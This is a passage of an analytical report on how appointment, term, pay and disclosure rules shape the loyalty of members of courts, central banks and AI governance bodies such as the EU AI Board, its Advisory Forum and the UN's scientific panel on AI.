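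The loyalty of home judges is little guide to how members behave on a panel that has no opposing parties. When Cambodia and Thailand disputed the land around a temple, each side's interest was obvious, whereas a report on the risks of a technology has no winner. Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own, a result that carries over better. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, analysed the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 and found that judges divide along similar lines to their home states in the UN General Assembly.

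These patterns can appear even when a judge's own state is not in the dispute. Governments seem unlikely to send instructions in every such case, so the usual cause is more probably selection or an outlook that judges share with others from their country. A panel whose members come from rival blocs could split the same way without any government interfering.

The European Court of Human Rights, where individuals bring complaints against governments, offers a better test of pressure. Each member state has one judge, who takes part in the cases against that state. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), the political scientist Erik Voeten studied the judges' dissents and found some evidence that insecure careers made judges favour their own governments, but none that they systematically used their rulings for geopolitical ends. His strongest finding was that judges differed in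 how willing they were to defer to governments in general. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to find violations by their own governments.

Before 2010, the judges' own convictions seem to have mattered more than their career worries. That year, the court replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. The change also applied to judges already in office, so many of them lost the chance of a second term.

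Hermansen and Naurin (2023), in *Shaping the Bench*, report that Stiansen (2022) found judges deferred significantly less to their home states after the reform. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, examined judges' arguments as well as their votes. They found that judges on non-renewable terms wrote more separate opinions, and that more of these criticised the appointing state and fewer defended it.

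The reform is probably the cleanest evidence of pressure in a real body. Some judges had been restraining themselves to win another term, and they behaved differently once they could no longer get one. For a panel that has no parties to a case, the closest equivalent would be a passage about the appointer's own conduct or industry. The reform is much weaker evidence of how members treat topics in which their appointers have no stake.

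### Single, non-renewable terms

A single term removes only the incentive to seek reappointment. A judge who can't serve again in Strasbourg may still want a post at home, so a young member on a short single term could be more exposed to pressure than an older one on a long renewable term. Single terms work best when they are long enough to end near the member's retirement or come with limits on later jobs.

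It also takes away the appointer's second chance to select. Hermansen and Naurin studied all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 on which a government could have reappointed a judge to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where judges serve renewable six-year terms. Judges were less likely to keep their seats when the government deciding on reappointment was ideologically further from the one that first appointed them. Because the court never reveals how judges vote, governments couldn't punish them for their votes, but they could still replace a judge whom their political opponents had chosen.

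The same study found that governments were more likely to keep judges who had held influential positions inside the court, as long as the court gave out those positions selectively rather than by rotation or at random. A renewable term can therefore reward good work in a way that a single term can't, though it also gives the court's leaders some power over their colleagues' careers.

Judges who are protected from pressure are also harder to hold to account. *Judicial Self-Government and the Sui Generis Case of the European Court* describes accountability at the Strasbourg court as limited, and suggests that this may be a direct result of the judges' independence. An appointer with only one decision to make also has every reason to make it carefully, so stronger protection against pressure may lead to more selection.

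### Protection from removal

The ECB's Statute lets a national governor challenge a dismissal before the Court of Justice, and Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, did so successfully. In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained him on suspicion of taking a bribe, then released him on conditions that included a ban on acting as governor. Latvia argued that the ban was a temporary measure in a criminal case rather than a dismissal. The Court treated it as a dismissal because a government could otherwise suspend a governor indefinitely without ever having to justify a dismissal. In February 2019, the Court annulled the ban because Latvia hadn't produced enough evidence of serious misconduct.

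The case shows that the rule can stop a government from removing a member on a bare accusation. It doesn't show that this protection changes how governors vote, and no government had accused Rimšēvičs of voting the wrong way. The rule also has a drawback, because the Court left the criminal investigation alone and Rimšēvičs was free to return to a body that sets interest rates for the euro area while still suspected of bribery.

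In the United States, the strength of protection against dismissal depends on how judges see the president's powers. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board only for specified reasons. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Donald Trump keep a member of each board out of office while they challenged their dismissals. The Court distinguished the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", so similar words in a statute may protect a central banker but not a labour official. Trump still announced in August 2025 that he was dismissing Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board. She challenged the dismissal in court, and was still a governor a year later when the White House threatened to fire her again.

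Even complete protection addresses only the threat of dismissal. A secure member can still follow instructions from a ministry that controls his or her next job, and a member the appointer chose for sharing its views was never at risk of dismissal.

### Publishing votes

Most independence rules make it harder for appointers to influence members. Publishing votes could make it easier, because appointers can see how members voted. But everyone else can see the votes too, and can ask a member to explain a suspicious pattern.

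Angeloni, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, argued in *Should votes in the ECB Governing Council be disclosed?* (2020) that disclosure could expose the ECB's governors to undue pressure and change how they vote. He considered this risk greater at the ECB than at the Federal Reserve because national governors hold most of the ECB's votes and no European institution has a say in choosing them. The Federal Reserve's regional presidents are a minority on their committee, and the Washington board has to approve their appointments. He wanted European institutions to help choose governors, and thought that politicians who call for more transparency should be prepared to consider this.

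The economist Barry Eichengreen took the other side in *ECB should vote in favour of transparency to improve trust*. He supported a proposal by Ignazio Visco, then governor of the Bank of Italy, that the Council should vote on important decisions and announce the results. He argued that independent officials must defend their decisions in public. He thought Europe's central bankers had shown no readiness to bend to popular opinion to keep their jobs, and that an obedient governor would fail to persuade colleagues and end up isolated.

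His last point fits Miran's experience at the Federal Reserve, where nobody else voted for a cut at the April 2026 meeting. But it assumes that most members resist. If ten governors faced similar pressure from indebted governments, they wouldn't be isolated, and they might win a vote on a council where governors outnumber the Executive Board. Eichengreen's claim about the governors' record is also hard to test while their votes are secret.

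The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, which published its votes long before it published its discussions. Members of its rate-setting committee had believed that staff erased the meeting recordings after writing the minutes. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Federal Reserve then agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings after this change. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, used software that identifies topics in text to compare newer and more experienced members, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build. It found that openness encouraged conformity but also discipline, meaning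 better preparation. A measure of how much members influenced one another suggested that discipline was the stronger effect.

The two studies are compatible, since a member can come to a meeting better prepared and still be less inclined to argue. But neither tests the fear at the ECB, because they measure how members behave when the public will eventually read their words, not whether members moved closer to the people who appointed them. They also concern transcripts, so they can't show what would happen if a body that already publishes its minutes began to publish votes.

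Secrecy does little to prevent selection, as the EU Court's reappointments show. It does protect members from punishment for a particular vote, which matters most to those who want another term. A body could publish each member's votes after that member's last chance of reappointment has passed. Researchers and journalists would get the record, but the appointer would see it too late to deny the member another term. The public would have to wait years for it, though, and an appointer could still use it when filling the next vacancy.

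### Who chooses, and who pays

If selection is the problem, the obvious answer is to let someone else choose the appointees. *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator* (2023) describes a heated debate over whether to stop parties from appointing arbitrators. Jan Paulsson, one of the first critics of the practice, calls it an "unprincipled tradition" that creates a "moral hazard". Van den Berg agreed with Paulsson that a list-based procedure might be the solution, but thought it was probably a long way off.

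Blind appointment is a milder reform in which the parties would still choose the arbitrators, but the arbitrators wouldn't know which party had chosen them. This would weaken the affiliation effect but wouldn't change selection, since an investor could still pick a lawyer known to favour investors. In a comment on Wolters Kluwer's post, Florence Jaeger wrote that arbitrators may work out who appointed them once the argument begins, because parties choose people whose views suit their case.

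The International Court of Justice shows why it matters who draws up the list of candidates. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect the permanent judges, so no single state fills a seat. But Posner and de Figueiredo explain that the candidates come from four-person national groups chosen by governments. By custom, the permanent members of the Security Council can also expect to have a judge on the court. Despite being elected this way, the judges vote for their own countries 88 percent of the time.

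An open call lets people apply without a ministry's support. That should make it harder for a government to place a loyal candidate, but none of the studies here compares members from an open call with members nominated by governments. An open call also gives power to whoever reads the applications, since an official choosing forty people from thousands can easily favour a school of thought. A government that had no part in the choice may find it easier to ignore the result. Members chosen this way may still face pressure from their home governments and employers.

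Full-time pay from the body addresses the employer's influence. Arbitrators are the extreme case of the opposite arrangement, because they are paid separately for each appointment. Peinhardt and Miller cite an estimate that arbitrators at the World Bank's investment dispute centre averaged $200,000 per case. Someone who lives on such fees has much more reason than a salaried judge to think about the next client.

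But a salary doesn't remove the biases members bring with them. The permanent judges of the International Court of Justice work full-time for a UN salary, and their home bias is about as strong as that of ad hoc judges. The seconded experts in Trondal's survey, however, felt more attached to the Commission than to the governments that paid them. Where people work may therefore matter more than who pays them. If so, a generous fee for a few meetings a year would achieve little. Paying members to work full-time at the body costs far more and excludes people who won't leave a laboratory or company. Those who do leave may soon fall behind in a fast-moving field.

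### Politicians on pension boards

Most of these studies measure votes or words, so they don't show whether biased members make worse decisions. The boards of US public pension funds can be judged by their investment returns. Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh found in *Political Representation and Governance* (2018) that funds with more state officials on their boards earned lower returns on private equity, which means stakes in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange.

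Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the shortfall, since the officials had relatively strong financial education and experience. Part of it seemed to come from poor investments that made political sense. It was also larger where the officials had received more political contributions from the finance industry. These patterns suggest that the officials' political ties affected the funds' choices, but they don't show whether officials were under pressure or sincerely believed in supporting local projects. State law often determines who sits on these boards, so a fund usually couldn't have added officials in response to poor results. But states that put many politicians on their boards may differ from other states in ways that also affect returns.

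Removing the officials wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Boards dominated by representatives elected by the fund's ordinary members also did worse than average, though by a smaller margin, which the study attributed to their lack of financial experience. Rules that keep out appointers with a stake in the outcome therefore also need to ensure that the remaining members know the subject. A scientific panel has no annual returns to show when it gets this balance wrong.

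Single terms are the only one of these rules for which there is good evidence from a real body that members changed their behaviour towards their appointers:

| Rule | Route it blocks | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, non-renewable term | Hope of reappointment, and the appointer's second chance to select | Fairly strong: after 2010, Strasbourg judges deferred less to their home states | No reward for good work, and less accountability |
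| Protection from removal | Threat of dismissal | The EU Court overturned Latvia's suspension of its governor, but there is no evidence of an effect on votes | Protects bad members as well as good ones |
| Publishing votes | Hidden bias and private deals, but it can make pressure from appointers easier | Indirect: the Federal Reserve's transcripts led to less open disagreement and better preparation | Members may play to an audience at home |
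| Selection by a third party from an open call | Selection by an interested institution | Indirect: electing judges from lists that states control left a strong home bias | The third party gains power, and governments may ignore the body |
| Blind appointment | Affiliation with the appointer | A gap of about 20 points in an experiment with an imaginary case | Members may guess, and appointers can still choose allies |
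| Full-time pay from the body | Dependence on an outside employer or the next client | Mixed: salaried judges still favour their home states | Expensive, and active experts may decline |

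## AI boards of government and stakeholder representatives

None of these rules protects the members of the EU's AI Board. Each representative's government chooses them, decides whether they get a second three-year term, and can probably recall them, since no rule prevents it. Under the rules of procedure that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted at its first meeting, each country has one vote, which its representative casts "on behalf of" that country. Board members are therefore meant to act as delegates of their governments, like the officials on comitology committees.

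The rules also settle who pays, which the founding article left open. Members get no fee, and the Commission refunds their travel only in exceptional cases, so governments have to pay for their own representatives to take part.

### How the Board decides

The Board's secretariat is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office has no vote, but it drafts the agenda with the chair, writes the minutes and chairs the sub-groups. It should add an extra agenda item if at least three countries ask for one and give reasons.

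A national representative chairs the EU AI Board. The rules gave the chair to Hungary until the end of 2024 and then to Poland and Denmark for six months each, following the order of the Council of the EU's presidency. Cyprus chaired the Board in June 2026 while holding the presidency, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

The Board tries to decide by consensus, which the chair can declare unless somebody objects. Any member can ask for a formal vote, and a simple majority of members, 14 out of 27, then decides, regardless of population. In principle, the 14 smallest countries, with about 12 percent of the EU's people, could outvote the other 13. Governments would hardly accept that for binding rules, and presumably accept it here because the Board only advises.

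In a written vote, a member who doesn't reply counts as agreeing. If nine countries approve a draft opinion, six reject it and twelve don't answer, the draft passes by 21 to 6. Officials whose ministries hadn't looked at the draft count as voting for it.

Representatives probably often receive instructions late or not at all. Members normally get documents seven days before a meeting, or three days in urgent cases, and a written vote can close after five working days. A ministry can form a view that quickly only on subjects it already follows. Many representatives therefore probably rely on their own sense of what the ministry wants, as comitology officials in the Maastricht survey seem to have done. Fewer than half of those officials usually had clear instructions.

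### What a delegate owes the mandate

If members are supposed to speak for their governments, it is less clear what serving the mandate would mean. The Board's mission is to help the Commission and the member states apply the AI Act consistently and effectively, but also to promote the use of AI and develop an AI sector that is both "competitive" and "trustworthy". Governments that want light rules and those that want strict ones can each find support in that text.

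The founding article is more specific about members' powers at home. In the European Commission's edition, governments must give their representatives the power to coordinate the national authorities that apply the Act. Suppose the Board adopts a strict reading of an obligation by 20 votes to 7, and the Dutch representative votes against it on instructions from The Hague. That vote doesn't breach the representative's duty. But the Board's opinion isn't binding, so it has an effect only if national regulators follow it. The representative serves the mandate by explaining the Board's reasons to the Dutch regulators and pressing them to use the common reading, but serves the ministry by quietly letting them ignore it because the ministry would prefer that. Researchers could later look for either behavior by comparing each country's guidance with the Board's opinions.

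The work at home is probably the harder part for most members. The Board's calendar lists ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, with no more than four in any year. Trondal's 2002 study found that officials who only visited Brussels for meetings were less attached to the EU side, which suggests that Board members will keep their ministry's outlook. Officials on the sub-groups, which meet regularly, might change a little more, although they too come through official channels. The European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025) shows that the AI Office wrote to the member states' ambassadors to the EU when it wanted members for new sub-groups in July 2025.

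The conflict-of-interest rules also treat members as government representatives. Invited experts and observers must declare any interest that might compromise them, but representatives of public authorities need not. No rule stops a member from voting on a matter that mainly concerns a company from their own country. When the Danish and Estonian supervisors did something similar at the European Banking Authority, the Ombudsman objected because the law required them to act only in the EU's interest. AI Board members have no such individual duty, so the same conduct would be easier to defend, even though the Board as a whole must be impartial.

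The exemption makes less sense for private interests, such as shares or a job offer. National civil service rules presumably cover those, but the Board itself doesn't ask about them. Officials who work on AI can find jobs outside government. Jan Kavalírek, formerly the Czech government's commissioner for AI and a deputy minister, now represents a group of Central and Eastern European industry and research organisations in Brussels, according to *Industry and research in Central and Eastern Europe speak with one voice*. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, or that he ever sat on the Board. But an official who hopes for a good next job may want to please an industry as much as a minister.

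Confidentiality gives members some protection from companies. Members are barred from disclosing what they learn in meetings, and under rules the Commission adopted in July 2026, a company facing a fine cannot see the Board's internal documents. Lenovo's critics could attack it because they knew how it had voted on 5G. An AI company would have more trouble finding out which government argued against it, unless an official told it.

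### The Board's record so far

The European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 24 March 2025, records every adopted decision as a consensus and attributes no opinion to a named country. Opinions are usually attributed to "several AI Board members". One member brought up how detailed the minutes should be, and the Board agreed that anyone who wanted a position on record would have to say so while speaking.

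That arrangement lets governments choose when the public sees their positions. A minister can have the representative ask for a note in the minutes to get credit at home for resisting a burden on business, or stay anonymous to avoid explaining a concession. Any named positions in later minutes will therefore probably make members look more loyal to their governments than they are.

Several members did openly press one interest, wanting the Commission to consult member states more and give them longer to respond. All the governments share this interest against the Commission, which fits Pollack's account of comitology committees as a way for states to keep the Commission in check. The Board also put off a request from two European Parliament committee secretariats to attend as observers, though it accepted another organisation's request to observe a sub-group. The minutes don't include a reason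 for the delay. The Board might have wanted to keep the Parliament at a distance, or only to check the legal position.

According to the European Commission, the Board has since joined it in confirming that two voluntary codes of practice, one on general-purpose models and one on labelling AI-generated content, are adequate for showing compliance with the Act. The Board's standards sub-group also surveyed governments on which further standards they needed. Each delegation sent a single answer after consulting authorities, standards experts, industry and researchers, and civil society only "where appropriate". Members were clearly acting as delegates of their governments here, because each country settled its view before the sub-group discussed anything. In the Maastricht survey, many comitology officials gave much weight to firms and interest groups from home, and the same firms probably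 influenced some of these answers.

The 2025–26 changes to the AI Act would have been the obvious occasion for governments to disagree. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes postponed the duties on high-risk systems, reduced paperwork for smaller companies and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Governments had views about the Act's burdens. Kavalírek, for example, has boasted that the Czech Republic was the first to propose removing unnecessary bureaucracy from it at EU level.

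Governments settled their differences in the Council, where ministers vote on laws. They agreed their negotiating position on 13 March 2026. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) records that Cyprus updated the Board on the talks a week later. The Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board includes no opinion on the changes. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the final vote of 29 June, and the Council publishes how each government votes on a law. The Board has to publish its agendas, participants and minutes, but not its votes, so even a serious split may leave no public record.

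Independent regulators behaved differently. The European Data Protection Board brings together national data protection authorities, which EU law requires to be independent of their governments. In January 2026 it considered a joint opinion on the changes with the European Data Protection Supervisor (minutes in EDPB 2026), and the two then issued it. The contrast illustrates what each body is for. A government that has a vote in the Council gains little from having its official also write an opinion, which would have to either repeat the government's position or contradict it.

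### The committee that can block the Commission

Governments have more power in a separate committee than on the Board. Springlex's *Article 98 Committee procedure*, which reprints the relevant part of the AI Act, shows that the committee is an ordinary comitology committee that uses the examination procedure. The Board may discuss the Commission's drafts beforehand, but only the committee can stop the Commission from adopting one.

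The committee has backed at least two measures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) set up the scientific panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) governs how the Commission tests general-purpose models and fines their providers. According to both texts, the measures accord with the committee's opinion. A favourable opinion requires a qualified majority, but neither text gives the number of votes for and against.

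Both measures affected national interests. The testing measure lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, which matters most to the few countries with large AI developers. The scientific panel measure guarantees every country at least one of its nationals on the panel if a suitable person applies. National officials would probably like this guarantee, though the Commission drafted it and justified it as fair geographical representation.

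A third measure, on the supervised test environments that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes, also has to pass the committee. The measure was still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on it in EDPS (2026).

Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues found far more dissent on comitology committees when the votes had consequences. If that pattern holds, the AI Board will show little dissent even when governments disagree, and the disagreement will appear in the Article 98 committee. A researcher who read only the Board's minutes could easily conclude that its members shared a commitment to the mandate, when they had simply had little reason to dissent.

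### Whom the Advisory Forum's members speak for

The Advisory Forum gives seats to stakeholders instead of governments. The European Commission says it chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. They serve two-year terms, renewable once. Five more seats belong permanently to the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board. The Commission must consult the Forum when preparing requests for standards or drafting common specifications, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

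CEN and CENELEC run the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, and they also hold permanent seats on the body that advises the Commission on what to ask of that committee. They know well what the committee can deliver, but they have an interest in the Commission asking for something easy.

Members could be speaking for an employer, for a sector or for themselves, and the founders' language supports more than one reading. The AI Act refers to members as stakeholders, which suggests that they have something at stake, but it also calls for recognised expertise. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* promises "independent technical expertise" from people who come partly from industry. Members' organisations seem to regard the seats as at least partly theirs. ALLAI (2026), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, announced that it was "honored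 and proud" of its president's selection, and in the same announcement repeated the Commission's phrase about independent expertise.

A company's policy lawyer on the Forum depends on the company for a salary and on the Commission only for a second term, and would probably give up the second term if the company's interests conflicted with the Commission's. A small charity has fewer ways to reach officials, so its nominee may have more reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. Company members are therefore probably more loyal to their employers than charity members are to theirs, even if both care equally about the mandate.

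One early sign suggests that charities are less cautious about criticising the Commission. Karolina Iwanska, who works for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), sits on the Forum. A few weeks after her selection, ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) criticised the Commission for a slow selection and an unbalanced result. The complaint came from her employer rather than from her, but the Commission will decide in 2028 whether to give her a second term, and she had nothing to gain from irritating it.

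#### The complaint about balance

ECNL counted 36 of the 174 members as representatives of registered non-profit organisations and concluded that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

The figure of 36 non-profits doesn't by itself show a breach of the Act, which requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Academics normally count as non-commercial, so the Forum's 174 seats would be split evenly, with 87 on each side, if another 51 members came from universities and similar institutions. But many trade associations are also registered as non-profits, so 36 may be too high as a count of public-interest groups. A table sorting all 174 members by interest would show whether the Forum is balanced, and the Commission is in the best position to publish one.

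Voting rules may matter more than the number of seats. If all 174 members voted and opinions needed two-thirds, 116 votes would pass an opinion and 59 would block it. The 36 couldn't block one on their own. The Global Fund avoids this by requiring two-thirds on each side of its board, which gives the smaller interests a veto as a group. ECNL sent the Commission recommendations on the Forum's rules. As of early July 2026, members had neither adopted the rules nor chosen their two co-chairs.

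Large companies may be overrepresented among the co-chairs, because experienced people tended to become chairs at the standards bodies that Baron and Kanevskaia studied, and the largest companies employ many such people. The Act addresses part of this problem by applying the balance requirement to the co-chairs as well, a rule more like 3GPP's than the IETF's.

#### Nine months without a Forum

The call for applications closed in September 2025. On 29 April 2026, ECNL (2026) and other civil society groups and researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to complain that they still had no results and no date for a first meeting. The Commission announced the members on 1 June, and they first met on 19 June, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026).

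By then, governments had finished most of their work on changing the Act. The Forum had no chance to comment on guidelines that the Commission was preparing in the first half of the year. Its members could not use their seats to serve the mandate in decisions made before the Forum existed. Companies and charities could still write to officials or lobby their own governments, but charities generally have fewer people to do it.

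### The expert group that dropped its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, including academics, employees of companies such as Google, IBM and Zalando, and campaigners from groups such as Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC. Their main task was to write ethics guidelines, which appeared in April 2019.

On the day the guidelines were published, one member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked them in a *Der Tagesspiegel* article called "Ethics washing made in Europe". He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the word "non-negotiable"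 could be removed. Many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a positive vision of AI, then insisted on cutting the phrase "red lines" altogether. The published guidelines discuss such uses as examples of "critical concerns".

Metzinger believes the industry representatives protected their companies. He may well be right, but his own account gives reasons for doubt. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped write the red lines, and some of the opponents came from outside industry. Ala-Pietilä may have softened the text to get 52 people to sign it, as a chair who values consensus would do regardless of his former employer. Metzinger called the guidelines vague and short-sighted, but also the best in the world on the subject.

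The group's December 2018 consultation draft confirms that members had not agreed on the passage about critical concerns. But it doesn't show who was on which side, so Metzinger's account of the industry members' role rests largely on his word.

Luciano Floridi, another philosopher on the group, was less disappointed than Metzinger. He argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the guidelines gave a clear benchmark for responsible development. He was defending the document as a whole rather than answering Metzinger point by point, and both accounts could be right.

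In June 2019, the policy recommendations of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. This was one of the proposed "red lines", a phrase that the same members, with the same employers, had refused to use in their voluntary ethics guidelines two months earlier. The AI Act later prohibited harmful forms of social scoring. Perhaps companies objected less to a specific ban on something they didn't sell than to an open-ended list of forbidden uses, which would make some members delegates of their industry. Another possible explanation, which would not imply this, is that members thought bans belonged in a policy paper rather than in voluntary guidelines.

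Declarations of interest would help a little, since they would show who had a stake in which uses. In her document request *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*, Manon Sebah asked the Commission for the members' full declarations because the public register didn't contain them. She also asked for the guidelines for judging candidates. The Commission's rules for its new scientific panel do require it to publish members' declarations.

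The episode suggests that the Forum's industry members will probably accept precise duties more readily than open-ended ones, and that they will win most easily when the chair wants everyone's agreement. Catelijne Muller, the ALLAI president who now has a Forum seat, was also a member of the earlier group, so at least one person will be able to compare the two bodies from the inside.

### Divided appointments in Texas and California

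Some American states let several politicians appoint members to the same AI body. This should make it easier to spot members who act as delegates for their appointers, because delegates with different appointers should disagree where their appointers do.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a seven-member council. The governor appoints three members, the lieutenant governor two and the speaker of the state's House of Representatives two. Members serve staggered four-year terms, and the governor picks the chair. The council can report to the legislature and train state agencies, but it can't make binding rules.

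Republicans hold all three of the appointing offices, and the three politicians may well want much the same things from the council. If so, it would look united whether its members were delegates or trustees. Dividing appointments helps show whom members serve, and protects a body from any one appointer, only to the extent that the appointers differ. Because the council is advisory, the politicians also have little reason to pressure its members. They probably influence it mainly through their choice of members, with any pressure coming near the end of a term if members can hope for another.

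California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 as SB 53, provides for a fourteen-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The secretary of the state's Government Operations Agency appoints eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three ethicists, consumer advocates or other public-interest advocates. The provision takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

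The labour members would represent unions that didn't appoint them. Suppose the speaker wants CalCompute to open quickly, and the unions want it to wait for guarantees about jobs at the data centre. A labour member might owe the speaker for the seat, the union for a salary and the public a good plan. The speaker could also have chosen, from dozens of union officials, those least likely to object, so unions might have little influence despite holding three seats. Letting unions nominate the candidates, as ICANN's constituent groups do, would reduce that risk.

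The consortium is due to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve, so the hope of reappointment shouldn't influence its members. If pressure shapes their positions, it probably comes from their employers or the hope of some other post. The secretary's eight appointees are a majority of the fourteen members and could outvote everyone the legislature's leaders chose. If the eight usually voted together and the labour members usually opposed them, that would fit the delegate view, but it would also fit a sincere disagreement between people who build computer clusters and people who represent the workers in them.

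## Scientific panels on AI

The founders of scientific panels ask members to report the evidence and not to speak for anybody, so it is harder to tell whom a computer scientist on a panel might serve than whom a union official on California's consortium might serve. But officials choose the panel's members, universities and companies pay them, and governments care what the reports contain. The UN and the EU each have such a panel for AI, and a third group of experts writes a yearly report on AI safety. The UN's climate panel has done similar work since 1988, so it is the best guide to what governments do when scientists write about something that matters to them.

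### From 2,600 applications to forty members

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025, without a vote. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to hold an open call and recommend forty people, with "due consideration to nominations from Member States". The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

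The ITU, the culture and education agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. The General Assembly then approved the Secretary-General's list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

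The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to one name could only accept all forty people, reject them all or abstain. The Assembly is therefore formally the appointer, but the officials who drew up the list held the power over each seat.

Those officials have interests of their own. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and lobby governments to strengthen their own position. He writes that governments did not want the digital office to run the panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI. The digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The panel's first report lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, five of them from ITU and UNESCO.

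So a member who wanted to please the appointer might have to please the UN rather than any government. The panel has some protection against this, because its findings need no UN approval and the three people who helped with drafting and editing report to the panel on content, although the UN's university employs them.

### Nationality and nomination

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each member's nationality, which doesn't show whether that country's government nominated them. Anyone could answer the call for candidates, and governments could also nominate people, but the list doesn't distinguish the two groups.

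Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work, since at least ten of the forty have posts outside their own country. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Mennatallah El-Assady, listed under Egypt, teaches at ETH Zürich. If Egeberg and Trondal are right that people's main job shapes their outlook most, Heidari should see AI much as her American colleagues do.

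No more than two members of the panel may share a nationality or affiliation. Two members are US nationals, but eight teach or have taught at American universities, and three more work for American companies. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have the maximum of two members. The rule stops a government or an employer from packing the panel, but one academic culture can still be overrepresented.

Governments still talk about panel members as their own. In June 2026 the panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. According to a machine-made record of the session, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Brazil's representative praised the Brazilian member for embodying the approach that Brazil "has consistently advocated". Poland and the United Arab Emirates said they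 were proud of their nationals. Such remarks show members that people at home are paying attention, though they are not instructions. Brazil's remark also suggests that its member may have been chosen for already agreeing with the government, which would then have little need to give instructions.

### Objections to the list

The United States asked for the recorded vote. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the Associated Press. She objected to giving authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

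The charge of overreach is the weakest of these, because the panel can't make rules and its founding resolution forbids it to prescribe policy. A respected assessment can still influence the rules that others make, so the worry about authoritarian influence needs an answer. The best one is that each country has few members on the panel and, according to Bengio, none of them has a veto. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss. The UN has published its selection criteria and the number of applicants, but these don't explain why these forty were chosen or show which of them had government backing.

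The American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, can hardly be delegates of their government, which voted against the panel. Kumar is a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Palmer is a linguist who, according to AP, has retired from the University of Colorado. Kumar might still have something to lose by taking part, since he may one day want a federal research grant. Palmer has less to fear because she is retired.

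Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, whom its representative described as the expert "nominated by the Russian Federation". According to the UN's summary of the debate, the representative said that Neznamov's links to Russian institutions included managing a leading state-owned bank. This slightly overstates his role, as he is managing director for "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank and doesn't run the bank. But the Russian state controls Sberbank, and Neznamov also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The state could probably affect his salary and career, which are two of the strongest means of pressure on an appointee.

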